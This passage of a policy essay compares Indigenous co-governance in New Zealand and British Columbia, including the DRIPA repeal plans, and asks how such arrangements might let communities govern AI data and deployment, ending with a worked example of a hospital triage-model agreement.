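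Christopher Luxon stayed on as caretaker prime minister and began negotiating with Opportunity. He warned that a hasty deal might collapse and lead to another election (Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026)). The talks were still going on at the start of December, when *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations* (Chapman, 2026) described some of Opportunity's policies as contradicting those of National's existing partners. A policy that began in one coalition agreement could therefore disappear in the next, or be kept to win another party's support.

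### What the Gitxaała ruling changed in British Columbia

British Columbia's legislature unanimously passed the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act in 2019, according to Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear case that tests UNDRIP legislation*. The Act commits the province to align its laws with the UN Declaration, and section 7 authorises consent agreements such as those with the Tahltan. For six years, governments could treat alignment as a long programme and set its pace themselves.

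The Gitxaała and Ehattesaht First Nations challenged British Columbia's online system for mineral claims, which let people register rights to minerals without anyone consulting the First Nation concerned. In 2023 a trial court found that this breached the Crown's constitutional duty to consult, but it took a narrower view of the Declaration Act (The Northern Miner's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear BC appeal over Indigenous rights*). The nations appealed.

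In December 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled for the First Nations by two votes to one, according to National Magazine's *Supreme Court to hear appeal on UNDRIP’s reach in domestic law*. The majority held that the Act brought the UN Declaration into British Columbia's law "with immediate legal effect" and that the mineral claims system was inconsistent with the Declaration (CFJC Today's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal in British Columbia mineral claims* (2026)). Courts could now decide whether other provincial laws were consistent with it, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' summary, *Supreme Court to Hear Landmark Case Involving Mineral Rights and Licensing Regimes*. First Nations no longer had to wait for the government to choose which laws to fix, though the ruling didn't give them a veto over mines.

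David Eby, then premier, belonged to the party that had introduced the Act. He called changing it non-negotiable, citing legal liability, and then proposed to suspend it. After First Nations leaders objected, he put off any change until the autumn (Waters, *B.C.’s DRIPA drama, explained*, 2026). He conceded in April that a leader could "move off confidently in the wrong direction". By October, both his party and the opposition Conservatives were speaking against the Act in an election campaign (Waters, *B.C.’s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue*, 2026).

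After the Conservatives won, the new premier, Lorne Doerkson, instructed ministers on 24 November to draft a repeal of DRIPA, which they could introduce as early as spring 2027, according to FVN's *First Nations "Lawyering Up" as Repeal of DRIPA Moves Forward* (2026). He argued that the Act had not improved relations and that First Nations were still in court over their rights. Robert Phillips of the First Nations Summit, which represents First Nations in treaty talks, called the Act a "mechanism" for implementing rights and warned of more litigation and protests without it. Phillips opposed direct confrontation and wanted to negotiate, according to Depner's *First Nations leader says he's open to talks with Doerkson* (2026).

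Some Indigenous people support repeal. Chris Sankey, a businessman and former Conservative candidate, argued that it wouldn't weaken First Nations' rights and that industry partnerships would still need their consent (Depner's *First Nations entrepreneur says repeal of DRIPA won't take away constitutional rights* (2026)). He is right that repeal can't remove Aboriginal and treaty rights, which section 35 of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982 protects. But a company that seeks consent to keep a project running smoothly can stop seeking it when the First Nation has less leverage. To enforce a constitutional right, a First Nation may need years in court and extensive evidence of its history on the land.

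Depner (2026) reports in *Notwithstanding clause may be option to override First Nation legal fight* that Doerkson also said he "would consider" using the notwithstanding clause to block legal challenges. This clause lets a legislature apply a law for up to five years at a time despite some of the rights in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It can't override Section 35, because that section isn't in the Charter.

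The Act remains in force for now, and the Supreme Court of Canada will hear the province's appeal on 19 and 20 January 2027. The docket for *Chief Gold Commissioner of British Columbia, et al. v. Sm’ooygit Nees Hiwaas* lists 33 interveners or groups of interveners, including the Council of the Haida Nation. Even if the court upholds the December ruling, the legislature could repeal the Act behind it a few months later. Repeal would not undo the finding on the duty to consult, which rests on the constitution, and the province has already added a consultation step to its mineral claims system. Repeal would remove the power to make new section 7 agreements, and what happened to existing agreements would depend on the wording of the bill.

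### The case against co-governance and the replies

Opponents of co-governance argue that citizens should have equal votes and equal legal rights, whatever their ancestry. David Seymour, the ACT leader, defended ending Mana Whakahono ā Rohe as an act of good faith towards other New Zealanders who "expect to be treated as equals". On this view, when an iwi appoints members to a public board, its people have a second route to power that other citizens lack.

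The Human Rights Commission replies that equality doesn't always mean identical treatment, and that groups with distinct rights may need different ways to take part in decisions. Its guide to the review, *What the Treaty clause review means for Māori and Aotearoa New Zealand*, cites a UN committee on racial discrimination that urged New Zealand to "preserve and strengthen co-governance". Both sides can accept one vote per person in elections, but they disagree about whether the Treaty left Māori with their own authority that the majority has no right to vote away.

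The equal-votes objection is stronger when a shared body governs everyone, as when Te Aka Whai Ora helped write a national health plan. It is weaker when an iwi seeks a say over a forest that the Crown took from it, or over records about its own members. The objection is weak against Mana Whakahono ā Rohe because everyone could vote for the councillors who made the final decisions.

The Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group, and Federated Farmers also complained about accountability, saying the agreements "override democratic decision-making". Tina Porou, an environmental consultant, answered that an agreement existed only if an elected council had accepted it, and that none of the agreements handed over decisions. Her argument is stronger, but the complaint is harder to dismiss for a body like Te Urewera Board, because voters outside Tūhoe can't remove its Tūhoe members, and some people within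 Tūhoe said they'd had no say before the huts burned.

Seymour also argues that Parliament never defined the principles in Treaty clauses, and that courts, officials and consultants keep expanding them. He wants elected lawmakers to define them. His opponents can reply that elected lawmakers also wrote the clauses, and that a majority in Parliament isn't a neutral judge of what the Crown owes Māori. ACT's attempt to define the principles, the Treaty Principles Bill, got no further than a select committee.

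Critics also object to cost and delay. Federated Farmers and the Taxpayers' Union complained of another layer of consultants, lawyers and reports. Mining executives in British Columbia say the Declaration Act has made project approvals uncertain. Porou, however, says the agreements made councils more efficient. The Human Rights Commission expects weaker clauses to lead to more litigation, because disputes will continue but be argued on less familiar legal grounds.

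Nobody has measured these costs well. The New Zealand government estimates that its planning reforms could remove about 45% of consent and permit applications, but that figure covers the whole overhaul, not just the ending of agreements with iwi. The $140,000 that Horizons set aside for 14 iwi entities is small for a regional council, although it excludes staff time and any spending by the iwi. British Columbia's experience partly supports both sides, because the Act and the plan to repeal it have both created legal uncertainty for miners.

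### Which legal footing lasted

| Arrangement | Legal footing | Who can change it | How long it lasted | What survived or remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Urewera Board and Waikato River Authority | Treaty settlement statutes | Parliament | Since 2014 and 2010 | Outside the Treaty clause review |
| Te Aka Whai Ora | Ordinary statute | Parliament | Two years | Partnership boards and provider contracts |
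| Treaty clauses in 19 Acts | Ordinary statutes | Parliament | Still law until Parliament acts | All clauses, for now |
| British Columbia's Declaration Act | Ordinary statute | The provincial legislature | Since 2019, with repeal planned | Section 35 rights |
| Mana Whakahono ā Rohe | Agreements under an ordinary statute | The parties, or Parliament | Nine years | Separate memoranda and settlement duties |
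| Mana Ōrite with Stats NZ | Contract | The parties, or Parliament | Signed in 2019 | Outside the review, which covered only legislation |
| Promise to keep existing planning agreements | Policy | Cabinet | Seven months | An option to sign narrower agreements |

Treaty settlements have lasted best, even though Parliament can amend a settlement Act as easily as any other. Their protection is mainly political. An iwi gives up its historical claims in exchange for a settlement, so a government that breaks the terms gives the iwi a reason to reopen those claims. The Crown had paid $2.74 billion in redress by 2025, and Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, warned that the planning changes could lead to expensive litigation over settled claims. Ministers who were willing to end dozens of planning agreements still said they would honour settlements.

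A settlement can lose some of its practical effect. Ngāti Tūrangitukua's settlement called for a closer partnership with Taupō District Council, and in 2022 the two signed a Mana Whakahono ā Rohe agreement to create one. The settlement obligation continues without that agreement, but the iwi and the council need another way to carry it out. Porou expects settled iwi to spend two years renegotiating their part in the planning system from a weaker position.

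An arrangement can also end because the government abolishes the institution it is part of. The coalition had promised to remove two seats that Parliament gave Ngāi Tahu, the main South Island iwi, on Canterbury's regional council. The Spinoff reports that a legal technicality prevented the removal, but that plans to abolish regional councils would probably end the seats anyway. A community with a vote on a ministry's AI committee would face the same risk whenever the government reorganised the ministry.

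A government can quietly let a contract expire without a vote in Parliament. In the Manurewa Marae dispute, agencies cut off data and paused contracts with Māori providers within months. Policy is weaker still, because the people who made it can drop it without the other party's agreement. Most of New Zealand's Māori data strategies and AI guidance for public agencies are policy.

There are too few cases to rank these legal bases with confidence. Settlements usually concern one iwi and a particular place, so they may attract less national opposition than a health authority or a rule covering every council. That could partly explain why they have lasted.

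The arrangements that survive best in practice also leave the community with knowledge or resources of its own. Ending a planning agreement doesn't erase what an iwi knows about its rivers, and a change of government wouldn't remove Te Hiku Media's recordings from its servers. Negotiators who expect a less friendly government later could therefore ask for copies of the data, encryption keys and several years' funding at the start, and for a clause specifying who must delete what if either side leaves.

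## Whether the precedents extend to other communities and larger AI systems

Hospital patients, benefit claimants and speakers of small languages also supply data that AI models learn from, and suffer from the models' mistakes. Most have no treaty, so they could follow the Māori and First Nations precedents only if something other than a treaty can entitle a group to decide. Rules made for one forest or one set of health records would also have to work for a model that people use everywhere.

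### What entitles a group to decide

Groups without sovereignty can claim a say on two grounds. The first is that they supply the data, which is theirs to give, so they can claim a say over its collection and its use in training. The second is that they bear the harm, which supports a say over where a system runs, how it is corrected and when it stops. Working examples include Manitoba's requirement for Indigenous involvement in studies that might stigmatise a people, and British Columbia's joint committee, which has voted on individual data requests for years.

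The two grounds can apply to different people. If a hospital in Nairobi buys software trained on chest X-rays from Boston, the Boston patients supplied the data, but the software's errors affect the Nairobi patients. A rule that gives a say only to people who supplied data would exclude the patients in Nairobi.

Traci Morris of the Tribal Nations Policy Institute, speaking on a panel described in Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence*, applies sovereignty to a nation's data, models, code, contracts and data centres. Unlike a nation, an affected group usually has to prove harm first, and it may lack the evidence. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) argues that meaningful participation requires people to know enough to decide whether to take part. A patient can't complain that software put her at the back of the queue if she doesn't know it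 did.

### Would wider use weaken Indigenous claims?

Indigenous peoples have reason to be wary of sharing their precedents. If a company puts a First Nation on a panel with a patients' charity, a union and a consumer group, and calls them all stakeholders, it treats a government as one interest group among four. The ideas behind Indigenous claims are also hard to transfer to other groups. Hill reports that Māori technologist Amber Craig describes data as a living treasure with its own ancestry, which people look after but don't own. An association of chatbot users couldn't honestly describe its members' chat logs that way.

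The best reply is that other groups can copy these arrangements without claiming the authority behind them. A minimum number of votes from each side, a sensible default when the sides deadlock and money paid in advance would work for a union as well as for an iwi. Other groups also have their own legal forms. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes data trusts, in which a trustee has a legal duty to use people's data rights in their interest, and data cooperatives, which resemble credit unions and let members vote on the rules and share the proceeds.

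This reply holds only if the two kinds of claim stay separate. If a treaty partner and a patients' group both have a stake in a project, the treaty partner needs its own vote rather than a seat on the general panel. The patients' group would also have a less secure position than the treaty partner, because no historical settlement backs its contract.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper mostly by researchers at Google and DeepMind, makes a similar distinction about participatory AI, which means involving outsiders in how developers build and govern AI. Citizens in a democracy have rights, and decision-makers answer to them, whereas participants in a company's exercise are there by invitation, so the exercise can't replace democratic politics. The paper also notes that British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs, which gave their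 orders an appearance of participation.

Birhane and colleagues describe two relevant cases. Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people in over 20 countries, built translation benchmarks for 39 African languages. Its members chose their own roles and voted on meeting agendas, without a treaty or government backing. But companies could take the resulting data and tools and keep most of the profit. Te Hiku Media refused to share its Māori recordings, and Birhane and colleagues count this refusal as a form of participation. They overstate the law when they write that data sovereignty laws often make such communities key decision-makers. Te Hiku protects its recordings with its own servers and licences, an approach other communities could copy.

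### A general model has no riverbank

The Te Urewera Board governs a forest with known boundaries. By contrast, a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, may draft a court filing in one country and answer a medical question in another, so nobody can list everyone it affects.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that this puts a "participatory ceiling" on how much any community can shape such a model. One cause is incentives. Companies exist mainly to protect shareholders' interests, often deny liability for what customers do with their products, and could face public criticism from a community board. The other cause is that people reason best about settings they know. A teacher can say a good deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should prioritise respect over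 clarity.

They propose moving some of the decisions closer to the people affected. Above the general model, they add a "subfloor" where non-profits, unions or local governments run shared tools and rules for one field, such as clinical care. Above that is a "surface" layer, which is one use in one place. In their hypothetical example, patient groups pool recordings of different dialects to improve software that transcribes medical appointments, and each clinic's patients and staff can still refuse to use it.

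Garrido-Merchán reaches a similar conclusion through the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed. She found that those that lasted for generations tended to share eight features, including clear boundaries, a say for users in changing the rules, monitoring, and penalties that grow with the offence. Garrido-Merchán combines these features with five layers of AI (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) in a 40-cell grid. He argues that a community that controls only one layer can lose at the others what it gained there, because it might, for example, govern its recordings perfectly but still depend on a company's chips.

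He places Indigenous data sovereignty only in the data layer and rates it strong on boundaries and collective choice. Graduated penalties are among the weakest features across the layers, because expulsion is the only penalty most groups can impose on a member who breaks the rules.

The grid is useful for finding gaps, but the ratings are his own judgement, as he acknowledges. Te Hiku trains and runs its own models, so it belongs in more than the data layer. His definition covers rules that communities make for themselves, as opposed to commands from the state. A board that Parliament created, with seats for the Crown, fits that definition badly. The taxonomy is therefore more useful to a group that wants to decide alone than to one that has to decide jointly with a government.

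### Who speaks, and for whom

Birhane and colleagues warn that the word "community" can hide who has power within it. Invitations to take part also tend to miss the worst-off people, who may lack the time, literacy or contacts. The disputes over the Te Urewera huts and Māori vaccination data show that even peoples with long-established institutions disagree about who represents them. Emergency patients have no such institution, so a company can pick a friendly charity to represent them.

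Choosing people by lot avoids that. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and governments. It would be harder to capture than a hand-picked panel, although nobody could vote its members out. It would also represent small peoples poorly. If 1,000 members were drawn at random from 8 billion people, the chance of including anyone from a people of 10,000 would be about one in 800. The assembly would therefore be a bad way to decide what happens to that people's health records, though it might be a good way to decide how fast AI should advance.

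Members who disagree with their group's decision need protection, whoever speaks for the group. If a council agrees to share its members' records and one member objects, the developer can simply leave hers out. The case is harder when the council refuses and a member wants to contribute. A sensible compromise would let her share her records for her own care but let the council block uses that reveal something about the whole group. A sovereign people may prefer a different rule and would be entitled to make it.

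### The arithmetic of many vetoes

The United States has 575 federally recognised tribes, and Tallgrass Institute notes that there can be as many approaches to AI as there are tribes. If a developer needs everyone's consent, and each of *n* peoples agrees independently with probability *p*, the chance that all agree is *p*^*n*. If *p* is 99%, that chance is about 90% for ten peoples and about 0.3% for all 575.

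Real decisions aren't independent, because peoples talk to each other and a developer can improve its offer. The calculation is still a good reason not to let every community block an entire system. A better rule limits each veto to what the community's claim covers. A people that refuses can take its records out of the training data, or its clinics out of the rollout, and the other 574 can continue with a smaller system.

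Some systems can't be divided like this. If a benefits agency uses one model to rank every applicant in the country, leaving one group out changes everyone else's rank. A joint body or a legislature has to decide such cases, and the equal-votes objection is strong there. Emergencies are another exception, as the Māori vaccination case showed.

Vetoes may also be less disruptive in practice than in theory. As of March 2023, British Columbia's joint committee had never deadlocked, though it has only two votes to reconcile.

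### Developers abroad, and what they offer

A Māori board can't summon an AI company in San Francisco, and a New Zealand court order may be hard to enforce there. The practical answer is to place binding requirements on the hospital or ministry that deploys the model, since it is local and can stop paying the company. This doesn't protect people who use a chatbot directly or address training that has already happened.

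The public has little formal say in the United States either, where many of the leading developers are based. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the White House accord that company leaders signed in September 2026 as voluntary and only "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls the emerging arrangement a national self-governing structure. The companies say they modelled the authority on the body that regulates American stockbrokers, but Austin points out that, unlike that body, the authority has no federal agency supervising it.

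*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project built public input into a model's rules. About 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles. According to Suresh and colleagues, Anthropic's developers kept those with wide agreement and dropped more divisive ones, such as those on whether to put the individual or the collective good first. Indigenous peoples might well differ from the majority on that question, so selecting for consensus could remove exactly what they wanted to say.

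OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise for its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the answers according to the Spec. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposals and, after internal review, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants, but it published the data and admitted these limits, which is more than many consultations do. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it is still investing in such methods.

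Anthropic itself wrote its current rules for Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers for their feedback. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes Anthropic's talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and the company hopes these talks "might inform" the constitution. Anthropic is also giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access that Anthropic's employees have.

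| What the developer offers | Who makes the final decision | Level of say |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on principles (Anthropic) | Anthropic's developers | Being consulted |
| Rankings of answers (OpenAI) | OpenAI's internal review | Being consulted |
| Feedback and talks on Claude's constitution | Anthropic | Being consulted |
| Access for outside evaluators (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Being informed, if the evaluators publish |

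None of these offers includes a binding say. Joint decisions are rare in smaller projects too. Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects in *Voices in the Loop* and classed three as co-governance. Another 39 were community-led, so communities more often run their own project than share power over someone else's. People took part in governance in 72 projects, in deployment in 33 and in model training in only 16. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German and warns that the collection isn't a census, so these figures describe the projects that were easy to find.

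### A triage model, decision by decision

Consider a regional health agency that serves 600,000 people, of whom 40,000 belong to one Indigenous people with an elected council. A vendor offers a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and wants to train it on the agency's past records, including those of the Indigenous people. The agency and the council sign an agreement before the vendor receives anything. The agency pays $1.1 million for the first three years into a fund that it can't take back. (All these figures are invented.)

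A joint board has four members from each side, and a motion needs three votes from each. Absent members send substitutes, so neither side gains from an absence.

| Decision | Who decides, and how | If there is no agreement | Budget | Remedy for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data to collect | The council, by two-thirds; any member can keep their own records out | The vendor gets no records from this people | $240,000 for a data officer who works for the council | The vendor destroys its copies, and the council's auditor checks |
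| Whether to train on it | The council, by a separate two-thirds vote | The vendor trains without the records | $150,000 for a spare model that never uses them | The vendor scraps the main model, and the agency uses the spare |
| Who may use the model | The joint board | No new users | $60,000 for legal advice | The vendor cuts the user off and pays a fixed sum into the fund |
| Where to deploy it | The joint board, for hospitals the people mainly use; elsewhere the agency alone, with the spare model | Nurses rank patients as they do now | $200,000 for a trial | The agency switches the model off at that hospital |
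| How to find and fix errors | Three clinicians, one from each side and one independent, by majority | Any one of them can pause the model for 14 days while they decide | $300,000 for reviewing cases | A deadline for the fix, then a fine, then termination; compensation for harmed patients |
| When to withdraw it | Either side, by majority of its own members, with 30 days' notice | The agreement ends after three years unless both renew it | $150,000 for the changeover | A court orders the shutdown, and the auditor checks |

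The spare model is needed because engineers can't reliably remove records from a trained model. A triage model is small enough to train twice, so if the council withdraws its consent, the agency can switch to the spare and keep the service running. The spare may make more mistakes with the people's own patients because it was trained without their records. Before it votes, the council can check this by having its data officer test both models on records that stay on the council's server. The council can consent to this test without consenting to the use of its records for training.

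Another option is federated learning, which Garrido-Merchán recommends for health. Each clinic trains the model on its own records and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. The council's clinics would keep their records, but the finished model would still contain what it learned from them.

The length of the trial depends on how many urgent patients the people has. Suppose the model ranks 5% of all urgent patients too low, but 8% of this people's urgent patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with a standard statistical test, reviewers need to check about 480 of the people's urgent cases. If there are 20 such cases a week, that takes 24 weeks. A one-month trial would probably miss the gap, and an agency could then report in good faith that it had found no evidence of bias.

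*The urban right to AI* (2026) argues for audit rights and pause triggers because powerful organisations can capture participation without enforceable authority. The 14-day pause is one example. The clinicians should also publish what happened to each complaint. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) finds that governance frameworks rarely link what communities say to changes in a system, and proposes a ledger to record those links.

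The agreement also needs a law that lets the agency share decision-making, because otherwise a court might hold that it had no power to do so. A health minister could probably still override the board. The agreement could limit the damage by requiring the minister to publish reasons and by ending emergency overrides after 30 days unless the board approved them.

Other patients could have some of these rights too. An association of disabled patients has no sovereignty and perhaps no shared records, but the model might rank its members badly. That possible harm is enough to justify giving the association the trial results, the power to trigger the 14-day pause, and a vote on whether to renew, but not a veto over another group's data.

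### The same hospital with a general-purpose model

If the vendor builds its tool on a large developer's general-purpose model, the council can still keep new records from the vendor. But the developer trained that model long ago and may not know what it contains about this people. Nobody will train a separate version for one region. The board's control over who uses the triage tool does not extend to the underlying model.

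The decisions about deployment, errors and withdrawal remain workable because the agency controls the hospital. Its clinicians can change the tool's instructions, add checks or go back to having nurses do the work. But if the fault is in the general model, they can only report it and hope it gets fixed.

If the developer replaces its model every three months, the results of a 24-week trial will always apply to a version that is no longer in use. The council could keep the 480 reviewed cases as a private test and run each new version on them before the hospital switches, which would take hours rather than months. The test would catch changes in how the model ranks patients, but not changes in how nurses respond to it. The contract would also have to let the agency stay on the old version until the new one passed.

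A developer has little reason to accept such terms from an agency with 600,000 patients, but it might accept them from a group of agencies and Indigenous health bodies buying on behalf of 60 million patients. That group would be a version of the subfloor that Suresh and colleagues describe. Its members would share tests and lawyers, and each people would have a separate veto over its own records and clinics. The group could bargain over versions, notice periods and repairs. None of the developers' public exercises has yet offered what it would need to get a vote on what goes into the general model.
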